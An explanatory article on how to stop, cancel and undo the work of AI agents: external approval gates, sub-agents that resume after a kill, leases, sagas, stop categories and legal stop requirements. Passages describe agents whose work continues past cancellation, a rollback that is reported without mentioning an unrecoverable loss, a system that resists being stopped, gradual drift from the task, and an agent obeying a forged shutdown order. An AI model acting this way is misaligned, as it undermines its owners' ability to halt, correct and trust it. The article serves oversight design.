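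When a task calls for two separate changes, a model may again request both at once. Khan gave GPT-4o five such tasks, including one to merge code and announce it, and it requested both actions together in all 500 runs. Such tasks are common in τ-bench, where the reference solutions to 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks include at least two consequential changes. The models in these experiments are well behind current ones, and newer models may combine actions more or less often.

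Khan also searched the frameworks' public bug trackers and found 13 relevant incidents reported by other people. Six involved repeated actions, two involved work that continued after being cancelled, and five concerned how LangGraph handles several approval requests at once. None described an action that took effect while someone was deciding whether to allow it. An owner may not notice when this happens, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that it is rare.

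### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a small separate program that every tool must ask for permission just before it acts on the outside world. The framework can still start actions in the wrong order, but an action cannot reach its commit point until the gate releases it. The gate runs through these checks in order:

1. If the owner has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released the same action, it refuses the repeat.
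3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action.

A thread that survives a cancellation may keep computing, but the gate blocks it from sending its email. With the gate in place, no action took effect after cancellation in any of the 1,200 live runs. The gate added about a millisecond to each change the agent made.

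All of this works only if no tool can act on the outside world without going through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, it bypasses every check without warning. Khan therefore recommends that the operating system block all network connections except the one to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time anyone uses it, which is inconvenient but safe. Shared files and other local channels need separate restrictions.

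The gate also relies on accurate labels. It detects a repeated refund only if both attempts carry the same label, such as the order number. If the software generates a new label for each attempt, the customer is refunded twice. In the example of the code and the announcement, the owner would also have to mark the announcement as needing approval, because the gate does not hold back other actions just because one is waiting. If the owner cancels just after the gate has released a payment, the payment still goes out.

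### Sub-agents, scheduled jobs and borrowed credentials

A gate can stop late actions only where someone has installed one. An agent may have started work in places its owner has forgotten about or does not control, and that work can continue even with the measure that worked for Yue in place.

An agent can delegate parts of its task to other agents, called sub-agents. OpenClaw automatically resumes recently interrupted sub-agents when its main program restarts, even after a hard kill, in which the operating system ends the program before it can record that it is shutting down. This is useful after a power cut, but after a hard kill the software has no record of whether the computer failed or the owner stopped the program on purpose. Someone who kills a runaway agent and later restarts the program could find a sub-agent back at work.

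Scheduled tasks can also run after an agent has been stopped. Willison's *11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (2026) quotes a notice about Cowork, an agent from Anthropic. If the computer is asleep or the app is closed when a task is due, Cowork skips the task, then runs it once the computer wakes or the app reopens. If an owner closes the app at 5 p.m. to prevent a 6 p.m. mailing, the emails may still go out when she opens it the next morning. To cancel the mailing, she has to delete the scheduled task.

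Credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let software use an account, are harder to trace. An agent often works with credentials borrowed from its owner and can use them to obtain others. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, by Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang, describes how authority can outlast the credential that first granted it. The agent may have used the credential to set up a job that runs by itself. It may also have prepared an operation, such as a payment, with a service that checks the credential only during preparation, so withdrawing the credential after that check does not stop the operation.

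Changing an agent's settings may not affect a run in progress. OpenClaw fixes the configured permissions when a run begins and keeps them until it ends, so an owner who tightens them during the run should also stop it.

### When can anyone say that everything has stopped?

Zhu and Wang show that a task can still have effects after its owner has cancelled it and received a confirmation, withdrawn the agent's credential and seen the agent's process end, even if all three observations are correct. In their example, the agent has already put a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside service. A worker program elsewhere then picks up the message and turns the reservation into a purchase.

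Shutting down the worker is not always a good answer, because it may also be serving another project whose owner wants it to continue. Zhu and Wang therefore ask a narrower question than whether the whole system is idle. They ask whether anything more can happen under one particular grant of authority. Before anyone may answer no, their protocol requires the following:

1. The owner retires the grant, and from then on nobody can issue new permissions under it.
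2. Every service on an agreed list sets up a *fence*, a check at the point of action that refuses anything relying on the retired grant.
3. Each service accounts for everything that could still carry the old authority, including delegated tasks, timers, queued messages and credentials. Each item must have ended, have taken effect before the fence went up, or have switched to a different grant that is still valid.
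4. The services match every handoff that one of them sent with a record of what became of it at the other end.

The last requirement deals with work in transit. One service may report that it has nothing left to send, then send a message a moment later. The receiving service may report an empty inbox just before that message arrives. Both reports were correct when made, but neither accounts for the message. If the first service has a record of 12 handoffs and the second can account for only 11, the shutdown is not complete. Zhu and Wang give each handoff its own identifier so that a duplicate cannot be counted in place of a missing one.

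The protocol has three possible verdicts. The grant is *quiescent* if all the evidence is complete and consistent, and *not quiescent* if some live work is known to remain. If evidence is missing, the verdict is *indeterminate*, however long the owner waits. A grant cannot be judged quiescent if it relies on an outside service that offers no way to check, block or time out its pending work. For many agents today, the correct verdict would be *indeterminate*, because they use ordinary websites that were not built to give such guarantees.

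Zhu and Wang tested their protocol on simulated late actions, with no real outside services. In two runs that relied on cancellation alone, and in one that retired the grant without setting up fences, an action the agent had already scheduled still went through. In the runs with fences, the fences rejected it, including in one run after a restart. All 17 tests came out as expected. The results support the logic of the protocol but do not show that companies would build the fences or keep the records it needs.

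Even a positive verdict covers only the listed services. It doesn't undo anything that happened before the fences were in place, and it doesn't mean the task was left in good order.

### Tasks that start when the agent goes silent

Stopping an agent can also start other work, as in Lu's example of a task that begins when the agent's regular signal stops. People have good reasons to build such tasks, such as restarting a crashed service.

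The order in which an owner shuts down an agent and its recovery program can matter. Suppose the agent sends a signal every minute, and the recovery program repeats the agent's unfinished work after three missed signals. If the owner stops the agent at 2:00 and discovers the recovery program at 2:05, the program has already been running for about two minutes. If she had looked for it first, she could have disabled it while the agent was still sending signals and then stopped the agent safely.

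She can do this only if she knows the recovery program exists. Lu therefore proposes that the system record all the work an agent starts, delegates or schedules, along with the permissions it uses. When someone orders a shutdown, a controller uses these records to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and withdraw access. The agent must not be able to edit the records, because it could then remove a task and the controller would not cancel it.

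Lu proposed this for test environments, where one organization controls nearly everything the agent can reach. It is harder to apply to an agent that works across other companies' systems. If the agent has set up a task that starts when a signal stops, and the task is on another company's server, the agent's owner may have to keep sending the signal until that company has switched the task off.

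## How can a plan be built so that it can still be changed or undone?

An owner who has stopped every part of a plan still has to deal with what it has already done. How hard this is depends largely on the order of the steps and on whether each step has a prepared way to undo or make up for it.

### Put the irreversible steps last

Suppose an agent is organizing a company dinner for 80 people. Cancelling the venue costs $200 and cancelling the food costs $300. The agent also has to pay the venue $2,000 and the caterer $3,000, and neither gives refunds. If the company cancels the dinner after the invitations have gone out, the agent has to apologize to all 80 guests.

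| Step | Bad order | Cost of cancelling now | Good order | Cost of cancelling now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Research venues and caterers | $0 | Research venues and caterers | $0 |
| 2 | Book the venue | $200 | Draft the guest list | $0 |
| 3 | Pay the venue | $2,200 | Draft the budget | $0 |
| 4 | Draft the guest list | $2,200 | Draft the programme | $0 |
| 5 | Send the invitations | $2,200 and 80 apologies | Draft the seating plan | $0 |
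| 6 | Order the food | $2,500 and 80 apologies | Book the venue | $200 |
| 7 | Pay the caterer | $5,500 and 80 apologies | Order the food | $500 |
| 8 | Draft the budget | $5,500 and 80 apologies | Send the invitations | $500 and 80 apologies |
| 9 | Draft the programme | $5,500 and 80 apologies | Pay the venue | $2,500 and 80 apologies |
| 10 | Draft the seating plan | $5,500 and 80 apologies | Pay the caterer | $5,500 and 80 apologies |

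Cancelling halfway through costs $2,200 and requires 80 apologies in the bad order, but costs nothing and requires no apologies in the good one. If the company is equally likely to cancel after any of the first nine steps, the average cost is about $2,870 in the bad order and $410 in the good one. The good order also reveals problems sooner. In the bad order, the agent drafts the budget only after it has paid the caterer, when it is too late to choose a cheaper one.

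Waiting can also cost money, because another customer may book the venue while the agent is drafting. If the chance of this is 10% and the next-best venue costs $1,000 more, waiting costs $100 on average. The good order saves about $2,460 per cancellation, so it is worthwhile if the chance of cancellation is above about 4%. A free one-week hold on the date removes most of the cost of waiting.

The agent cannot always leave payments until the end. If the venue requires payment before it confirms the date, the agent has to pay before sending the invitations, but it can still finish all the drafts first.

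### Check again just before the step takes effect

A check before each payment should confirm that the company still wants the dinner and that the amount, date and payee match the current plan. If the check comes too early, the plan may change between the check and the payment.

A check made too early contributed to a major outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes several copies of a program that updated the address records other software used to find a database service. Each copy checked only once, before it began, that its plan was newer than the one in force. One copy was unusually delayed. By the time it reached the service's main address, another copy had installed a much newer plan there, and the slow copy replaced that plan with its own older one. The other copy's clean-up routine then deleted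 the older plan, which removed every address for the service.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends checking authorization at every privileged action, especially after a delay, a retry or a handoff to another agent.

An agent may also notice a problem only after it has acted. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents whose tools returned only some of the matching records. In 63% of the runs where the model Qwen3.5-27B made an irreversible cancellation after seeing one page of results, its final message mentioned another matching record, but the cancellation had already gone through.

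### Sagas

If a database transaction fails partway, the database usually undoes all of its changes. But a transaction that runs for hours may keep other users waiting for the same data. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a series of shorter ones, called a *saga*, each of which takes effect as soon as it finishes. The system guarantees that either the whole series finishes or compensating transactions make up for the ones that already have.

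In a saga for the dinner, each outside step has a prepared remedy:

- for booking the venue, cancelling the booking
- for ordering the food, cancelling the order
- for sending the invitations, telling the guests that the dinner is off.

If the payment to the venue fails, the agent works backwards. It writes to the guests, cancels the food and then cancels the venue. This order is usually safer because later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, the agent may need the venue's booking details to cancel a delivery there.

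Agents are harder to fit into sagas than databases are, because they often choose their steps as they go. *SagaLLM* (2025) has a language model plan the steps and their remedies before work begins. It saves each step's inputs, outputs and reasoning, so the step can still be compensated for even if the agent that took it is no longer available. *Always-On Agents* recommends also linking each outside effect to the records that justified it. If part of the guest list proves wrong, someone can find the invitations that relied on it.

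In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) leave most of the recovery to ordinary software, which logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the same job. If neither works, RAC goes back through the log, runs the compensating tool for each completed call and reports to the model what it has undone. A developer can specify in advance that "cancel flight" compensates for "book flight". Otherwise, a language model chooses the compensating tool.

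In one of their tests, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed. To succeed, the agent had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one. Ordinary agents always failed, even with instructions on how to recover. With GPT-5.4, all the methods failed in all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the methods, but the failures with GPT-5.4 show that a more capable model does not guarantee a clean rollback.

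Recovery can also repeat many times without success. In another test, Perera and colleagues removed SagaLLM's usual limits and gave it a fault that no retry could fix. It went through ten rounds of planning, ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used five million tokens before it stopped. The researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so the original design might do better.

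Other systems differ in when they look for a way to undo an action. STRATUS keeps a record of completed actions, and a separate undo agent can reverse them. Before a tool call runs, *POLAR* (2026) looks for a sequence of actions that would undo it, so someone can inspect that sequence while they can still refuse the call.

### Where compensation fails

RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating tool. Since the venue gives no refunds, RAC could report that it had rolled back the dinner without mentioning the lost $2,000. Waghmare and Sufi use a safer default and treat an unknown tool as irreversible.

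A compensating step can itself fail, for instance if the venue's website is down. RAC then reports the error to the user, who has to finish the cancellation.

Other people may also act before the compensation runs. The steps of a saga take effect one at a time, so guests can book trains as soon as the invitations arrive, and sending an apology later does not get their money back.

An undo command, like restoring a saved copy, can remove a colleague's later work. Waghmare and Sufi also tested this with Git, a program that records successive versions of files. An agent saved a version, a colleague saved a newer one, and the agent's undo command then went back one version. This removed the colleague's version from the top of the record and left the agent's in place. When a guard first checked whether the agent's version was still the latest, it blocked the undo and preserved the colleague's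 work.

The same problem arises when several agents work at once. If a second agent has hired a band to play at the venue, the band has nowhere to play once the first agent cancels the booking. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that compensating for one agent's actions may therefore require coordinating with the others.

### When the agent does not know whether a step happened

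Sometimes a service carries out an action but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent then doesn't know whether to repeat the action, compensate for it or do nothing.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) created this situation in 12 simulated tasks, such as renewing a subscription. The study ran each trial twice, with and without the fault. Without the fault, agents completed 83.5% of trials. When the fault was added to those completed trials, the agents recovered only 46.7% of the time. When the software simply retried after an error, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate, such as a second charge.

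A common remedy is to label each request so that the service, like the external gate, can recognize a repeat. In the three of 12 tasks where the services supported these labels, the agents always recovered and never caused a duplicate. Most of the other services ignored the labels, so 45.4% of all trials with labels still produced duplicates. The main experiment used two small Llama models from 2024, but Sah and colleagues found a similar gap with newer commercial models. A more capable model could check whether the first payment went through, but only if the service provides a way to check.

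Delegation can also cause duplicates. If two sub-agents each have permission to book one venue, the company may end up with two. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that reserves part of the permitted quantity before each purchase. The system checks how much remains and makes the reservation in a single indivisible step, so two agents cannot both claim the last permitted booking.

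### Rolling back to the earliest conflict

Zhai and colleagues argue that how much completed work a revision can keep depends on how reversible the agent's actions are. If a completed draft conflicts with a new request, the agent can easily change the draft. If a booking conflicts, the agent has to pay at least the cancellation fee. If a non-refundable payment conflicts, no planning method can fully satisfy the request. This follows almost directly from the definitions of the action classes, but it means that adding a cancellation function to a booking tool can help where a better planner cannot.

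Their algorithm, the Revision Absorber, works as follows:

1. It goes through the completed compensable and irreversible steps in order. For each one, it asks a language model whether the step fits the revised request, and it stops at the first that does not.
2. From that step onwards, it reverses the reversible steps and compensates for the compensable ones. Irreversible steps go to a separate fallback procedure.
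3. It removes everything after the rollback point from the model's working context and plans the remaining steps again.

Suppose the company changes the dinner to an outdoor barbecue after step 8 of the good order. The earliest step that conflicts with this change is step 6, the venue booking. The agent cancels the venue and the food at a cost of $500, writes to the guests, and replans from the end of step 5. It keeps its research and the four drafts.

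Zhai and colleagues prove that this rollback point minimizes the cost of compensation plus discarded work. The proof depends on three assumptions:

- Only compensable and irreversible steps determine whether the earlier work still fits.
- Going back further never makes compensation cheaper.
- Going back further never reduces the amount of discarded work.

The scan's result depends heavily on these assumptions. The scan skips the draft programme because it is reversible, even though the programme may include a slideshow that nobody could see outdoors. Going back further could also be cheaper, because a venue might waive its fee if the company cancels two bookings together.

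The proof also compares only points to return to, and assumes the agent undoes everything after the chosen point. If the company only wants to switch to vegetarian food, the earliest conflict is the food order in step 7, but the algorithm also compensates for the invitations in step 8, even if they don't mention food. Cancelling only the food order would cost $300 and spare 80 guests a confusing message.

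The paper's use of "idempotent" can also mislead. Its idempotent class contains only actions that leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file. In computing, the word normally means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file is idempotent in that sense but may be irreversible.

In their main experiment, Zhai and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 on three simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, including planning an event. They compared seven methods in 1,008 runs, and a language model scored the results from 1 to 5. The table shows averages for five of the methods.

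| Response to the revision | Quality | Completed actions discarded | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knew about it from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Restarted from scratch | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Rolled back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Added it to the request and carried on | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignored it | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

The small difference in quality between rolling back and restarting could be due to chance. Rolling back discarded far fewer completed actions but used more tokens, so it helps most when losing completed outside actions matters more than using extra computation.

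The test conditions favoured rollback. The revision always arrived right after the first hard-to-undo step and contradicted it, so the agent rarely had more than one action to undo. The tools were simulations, so no real venue could refuse a cancellation or charge more than expected.

Rolling back helped less with a weaker model. On Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 2.07, compared with 2.08 for ignoring the revision and 2.48 for restarting. Rolling back also made little difference when the user only added something, such as another group of guests. In those cases, DeepSeek-V3 scored 3.60 with rollback and 3.63 when it carried on. When the user tightened a limit, such as the budget, it scored 2.72 with rollback and 1.92 when it carried on.

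### Revoking the old plan before saving its work

A revision can also arrive while the model is still writing. If the company switches to a barbecue while the model is drafting an invitation to an indoor dinner, the old text may still reach the harness. Aborting the model's request doesn't always prevent this, because some text may already be waiting for delivery. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) aborted 18 requests on vLLM, software that runs language models on servers, and still received a total of 170 obsolete tokens.

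Their system, RETIRE, comes from the chipmaker Nvidia and gives each version of a plan a number. It handles a revision in five stages:

1. *Advance*: the new version becomes the current one. The server rejects all further output from the old version, including text already in the queue.
2. *Fence*: the server starts no more work on the old version and prevents unfinished work from altering anything the new version will use.
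3. *Align*: the server finds the text that both versions share, such as the research on venues, and checks which of its saved calculations are complete and valid.
4. *Resume*: the new version starts from those calculations, so the model does not have to process the shared text again.
5. *Reclaim*: the server frees the old version's memory in the background.

Revoking comes before saving because otherwise the old version could keep producing output or change the shared calculations while the server saves them.

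From a month of recorded interruptions to coding agents, Zhang and colleagues replayed the busiest two minutes, which contained 24 interruptions across three tasks. They ran three trials, which gave nine final versions to complete. With ordinary aborts, the server delivered 40,499 obsolete tokens, and only three of the nine versions produced any output. With RETIRE, the server delivered no obsolete tokens, all nine versions made progress, and useful output rose from 9.77 to 54.0 tokens per second. When there were no interruptions, RETIRE slowed text generation by about 1%.

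The replay shows the value of revoking old work when interruptions are unusually heavy. The old and new versions had no text in common, so the replay does not test whether useful work can be saved. In a separate test with shared text, RETIRE cut the wait for the new version's first output by about 17%.

RETIRE controls output only inside the model server. If the harness has already sent the invitation, revoking the old version does not recall it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) applies a similar idea to actions outside the server. The system assigns the agent's authority a number that changes whenever the agent's effective permissions change. A check made just as an action takes effect can then reject the action if it carries an old number. As with the external gate, this works only if the service or a program in front of it makes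 the check.

### Permission that runs out

A new version number has no effect if the program that checks it never receives it. A lease avoids this problem because permission expires unless someone renews it. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed this method for computers that keep copies of shared files. A computer with a 10-second lease on a file can use its copy for that time without checking with the server. If someone wants to change the file and the server cannot reach the computer, the server waits for the lease to expire before making the change.

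In their model of an unshared file, 10-second leases cut the messages needed to keep copies up to date by 90%, compared with checking every time. Longer leases saved little more and would have caused longer waits after a failure.

For the dinner, the owner's software could give the agent a 60-second lease to send invitations and renew it every 20 seconds. If the renewals stop, the agent loses permission when the lease expires, even if no halt order can reach it. At one invitation every 2 seconds, the agent could send up to 30 more after the last renewal. This resembles the rule under which bombers returned home if no attack order arrived.

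A shorter lease stops the agent sooner but makes accidental stops more likely. With the 60-second lease, a network failure of up to 40 seconds never interrupts the work, and a failure of more than 60 seconds always does. A ten-minute lease would survive a failure of over nine minutes, but all 80 invitations could go out after the owner stopped renewing it. The mail program must also check the lease before it sends each message, or queued invitations will keep going out after the lease lapses.

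AWS's October 2025 outage shows how disruptive it can be when leases lapse by accident. The programs that managed AWS's physical servers held a lease on each server and renewed it every few minutes through a database service. When that service failed, the leases gradually ran out. Virtual machines that were already running continued to work, but customers could not start new ones.

The database recovered at 2:25 a.m., but AWS needed until 5:28 to restore all the leases. So many servers needed new leases at once that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this and eventually limited incoming work and restarted some of the managing programs. Anyone who uses leases for many agents should test renewing them all after an outage.

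### Delay, approvals and lost capability

Every approval takes someone's time. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to 1,209 recorded agent runs that contained no attack. Their main rule, which took account of reversibility and what the agent had read, would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Of the 770 runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an approval request.

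A rule limited to high-severity actions would have triggered fewer requests, 1,087 in the same runs, but missed more attacks. Waghmare and Sufi also examined 29 runs in which an attack succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The high-severity rule would have triggered requests for nine of those actions, and their main rule for all 29.

If a private file has a saved copy, an agent can sometimes change the file without asking for approval, because the owner can restore it if the agent damages it. In the runs without attacks, though, saved copies would have eliminated only one of the 1,904 approval requests.

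Approvals also work only if people read the requests, and the Citigroup trader overrode hundreds of warnings in a single pop-up. If each approval for the dinner takes five minutes, asking before the two payments adds ten minutes, while asking before all ten steps adds 50 and makes someone more likely to approve the payments without looking.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* allows actions that nobody can compensate for, but only with explicit authorization. A rule that blocked every irreversible action would prevent the agent from paying the venue, so the dinner could not go ahead.

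Sometimes the owner can pay to make a step reversible. Suppose the venue will make the $2,000 payment fully refundable for an extra $150. The refund option is worth buying if the company is more than 7.5% likely to cancel after paying. If the chance is lower, the company does better to pay the non-refundable price and have someone confirm the booking first.

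## When does stopping do harm, and who should decide?

Stopping a task at the wrong moment can itself do damage. Moltke made this objection in 1914, warning that an army turned around in mid-deployment would be a crowd without food. Whoever stops a plan therefore needs to know its nearest *safe state*, a condition in which a half-finished task can be left without causing further harm.

### When half done is worse than done or never begun

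A refinery or chemical reactor holds hot material under pressure, often in the middle of a reaction. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez explains that cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause the runaway reaction or toxic release that operators wanted to prevent. Operators therefore shut a plant down in a set order. If a reaction gives off heat, for example, they stop the feed first and keep the cooling pumps running until the reactor has cooled.

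A plant or machine also has to stay safe after it stops. On 5 July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Hand brakes and air brakes held it in place, but the air brakes needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

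An aircraft on its takeoff run reaches a speed above which stopping is more dangerous than taking off. Pilots call this the decision speed, or V1. Suppose a plane gains and loses speed at 2 metres per second every second, and its pilots take 2 seconds to react. To reach a speed of *v* metres per second and then stop, it needs

*v*²/4 + 2*v* + *v*²/4 metres of runway.

A plane that aborts its takeoff at 60 metres per second uses 1,920 metres of runway in total, which fits on a 2,000-metre runway. At 70 metres per second it needs 2,590 metres, so it would run off the end. Above V1, the highest speed at which pilots can begin to abort and still stop on the runway, they normally take off even if an engine has failed, then fly around and land.

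The same thing can happen when an AI agent moves a shop's 100,000 customer records to a new database. The agent copies each record and then deletes the original, and the shop's website switches to the new database only at the end. If the owner stops the agent halfway, 50,000 customers cannot log in, because the website still reads from the old database. All 100,000 could have logged in if the agent had never started or had been allowed to finish. A better plan would copy all the records, check them, switch the website over and only then delete the originals.

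### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The first two columns below follow *Stop Categories*, a guide by the robot maker Universal Robots. The third is an analogy to software agents, which the standard does not cover.

| Category | Machine | Software agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Loses power immediately | The harness ends the agent's process and blocks its access at once |
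| 1 | Stops under control, then loses power | The harness brings the task to a safe state, then ends the process and blocks access |
| 2 | Stops under control and keeps its power | The agent pauses at a safe state, with its process and access intact |

A category 0 stop would leave the shop's records half moved. A category 1 stop avoids this but gives a faulty agent more time to do damage. A category 2 stop makes it easy to continue, which helps when the owner only wants to ask a question. The sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category* says categories 0 and 1 are suitable in an emergency but category 2 is not. The same rule makes sense for agents, because a paused agent that still has its passwords could start again.

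Even a category 0 stop takes time. A heavy machine keeps moving after it loses power, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of its way until it has come to rest. An agent's orphaned work, such as a command still running on another server after the agent stops, is a similar danger.

Restarting needs care too. According to Kollmorgen, which makes motors and drives, a stop must take priority over a start, and resetting the stop must not create a hazard. A harness that automatically resumed deleting records after a restart would break the second rule.

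A category 1 stop also depends on the component that carries out its controlled part. If the owner suspects that the model is at fault, the harness should finish or undo the current step with fixed code instead of asking the model to do it. A timer can trigger a category 0 stop if that code takes too long.

### Stop now, at the next safe state, or finish?

Suppose the agent moves the records in batches and, after each batch, tells the website where to find them. Every batch then ends in a safe state. Partway through a batch, an alarm suggests that the agent may be corrupting records. The owner has three choices:

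- Stopping now costs $3,000 in repairs and lost sales.
- Stopping at the next safe state, 10 minutes away, costs $1,000, because someone has to finish the move another day.
- Finishing takes 60 minutes and costs nothing extra if the alarm is false.

Let *x* be the expected damage per minute, which is the chance that the alarm is true multiplied by the damage per minute if it is. The expected costs are then $3,000, $1,000 + 10*x* and 60*x*. If a true alarm means $1,000 of damage per minute, these costs are as follows.

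| Chance that the alarm is true | Stop now | Next safe state | Finish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $3,000 | $1,100 | $600 |
| 10% | $3,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| 50% | $3,000 | $6,000 | $30,000 |

Finishing does the least harm when the chance is below 2%, and stopping at once does the least when it is above 20%. In between, the owner should wait for the next safe state before stopping.

Smaller batches make the choice easier. If the next safe state is only one minute away, waiting costs $2,000 even when the alarm is certainly true, so waiting is always better than stopping at once. But the calculation assumes damage builds up steadily. If the agent's next action might delete the only backup, the owner should stop it immediately.

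The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes. Its order took effect at once but let planes already in the air continue to the next safe state, their "soonest planned landing".

### False alarms, forged orders and obstruction

People sometimes stop things without a good reason. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, according to *The Law of Stop*. They caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

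Making a stop harder to find can also do harm. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. In Boston in February 2026, a man was trapped on an escalator for more than 20 minutes while people walked past without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. Boston's transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

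Railways limit the harm from false alarms by making an alarm's effect depend on where the train is. On current British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. But passengers need to know that someone has received the alarm. When smoke filled a carriage on the London Underground in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and climbed out onto the track. A harness that postpones a halt until the next safe state should therefore acknowledge the order at once and tell the user when it will take effect.

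Forged orders are a greater danger for agents than for trains. In one case that Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator privileges. Checking the sender's identity with a system outside the agent would have prevented this. The harm would also have been smaller if a halt order could only halt the agent, and deleting files or transferring access required separate approval.

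Someone with real authority can also misuse it. An employee who opposes a project could stop its agent repeatedly until a deadline passes. Recording who ordered each stop and why would discourage this, as would making each stop expire unless a second person renews it. When a stop expires, a person should decide whether to restart the agent, since an agent that restarted by itself could repeat the original harm.

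Governments can also stop more than they need to. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access did not return until 1 July. Perez proposes that emergency orders name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, expire after a short period and set conditions for resuming.

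### How stops fail

Perez distinguishes four kinds of interruption. An escalator needs a *simple* stop, which anyone nearby can trigger. A chemical plant needs a *sequenced* stop, carried out by trained operators. A railway needs a *networked* stop, because stopping one train affects those behind it. AI agents need a *distributed* stop, because several companies each control part of the system and the agent may work around the attempt to stop it.

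*The Law of Stop* then sets out six scenarios in which a stop fails:

- *Speed*: an agent sells off a portfolio before its owner can read the confirmations.
- *Access*: an agent lets an oven overheat, and the only person in the kitchen is a child without an account.
- *Aftermath*: an agent cuts the power to desalination plants, which take days to recover after someone stops it.
- *Evidence and resistance*: a dangerous system resists being stopped, and proof of the danger is hard to obtain.
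- *Drift*: an assistant strays from its task in small steps, none of which seems to justify a stop.
- *Failure to decide*: pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable landing approach, but do so only about 3% of the time.

A faster or more reliable stop button would help with the first of these and perhaps the fourth. It would not help the pilots, who can already stop and have been told to.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

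Perez also studied about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. He excluded those in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213. In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Companies, regulators, courts or infrastructure providers stopped it in 209 of the other 241 incidents, and automatic cut-offs inside the system did so in the remaining 32.

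The 80% doesn't measure the chance that an attempt to stop an AI system will fail, because the database collects things that went wrong and so misses many cases in which someone stopped a system before it did harm. Perez also counted a fatal car crash as having no stop even if the company later changed its software, and many such harms are over before anyone could intervene.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified every incident separately. They agreed on what had stopped the system, if anything, in about 80% of the retained incidents, but they would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance because most incidents had no stop. They agreed only 60% of the time on whether a stop had been feasible.

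Perez settled the disagreements with a fixed procedure, which he registered after looking at the disagreements in 200 incidents but before applying it to the full set. He also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly from the harder cases, and changed five, so two models can make the same mistake. The main result does not depend much on how he settled the disagreements, since 83% of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically had no stop.

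His finding about the reasons is less secure. In 632 incidents, Perez judged that a stop was possible but lacked the necessary legal authority (506 incidents) or technology (126). Under his coding rules, deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms automatically counted as a legal gap. Both models' outputs cite this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those cases counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%.

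For autonomous systems, by contrast, the missing element was technical in 30 of the 35 incidents where no stop was possible. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles or robots, so the study offers little evidence about agents that work with email or databases.

### What the law requires

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding stopping requirements. That count is generous, since it includes a California law that requires AI providers to revoke the licence of a customer who disables the labelling of AI-generated content. Only three of the seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system while it is running.

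Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene or interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt in a "safe state", a term the Act does not define. Article 26 requires a *deployer*, the organization using the system, to suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk.

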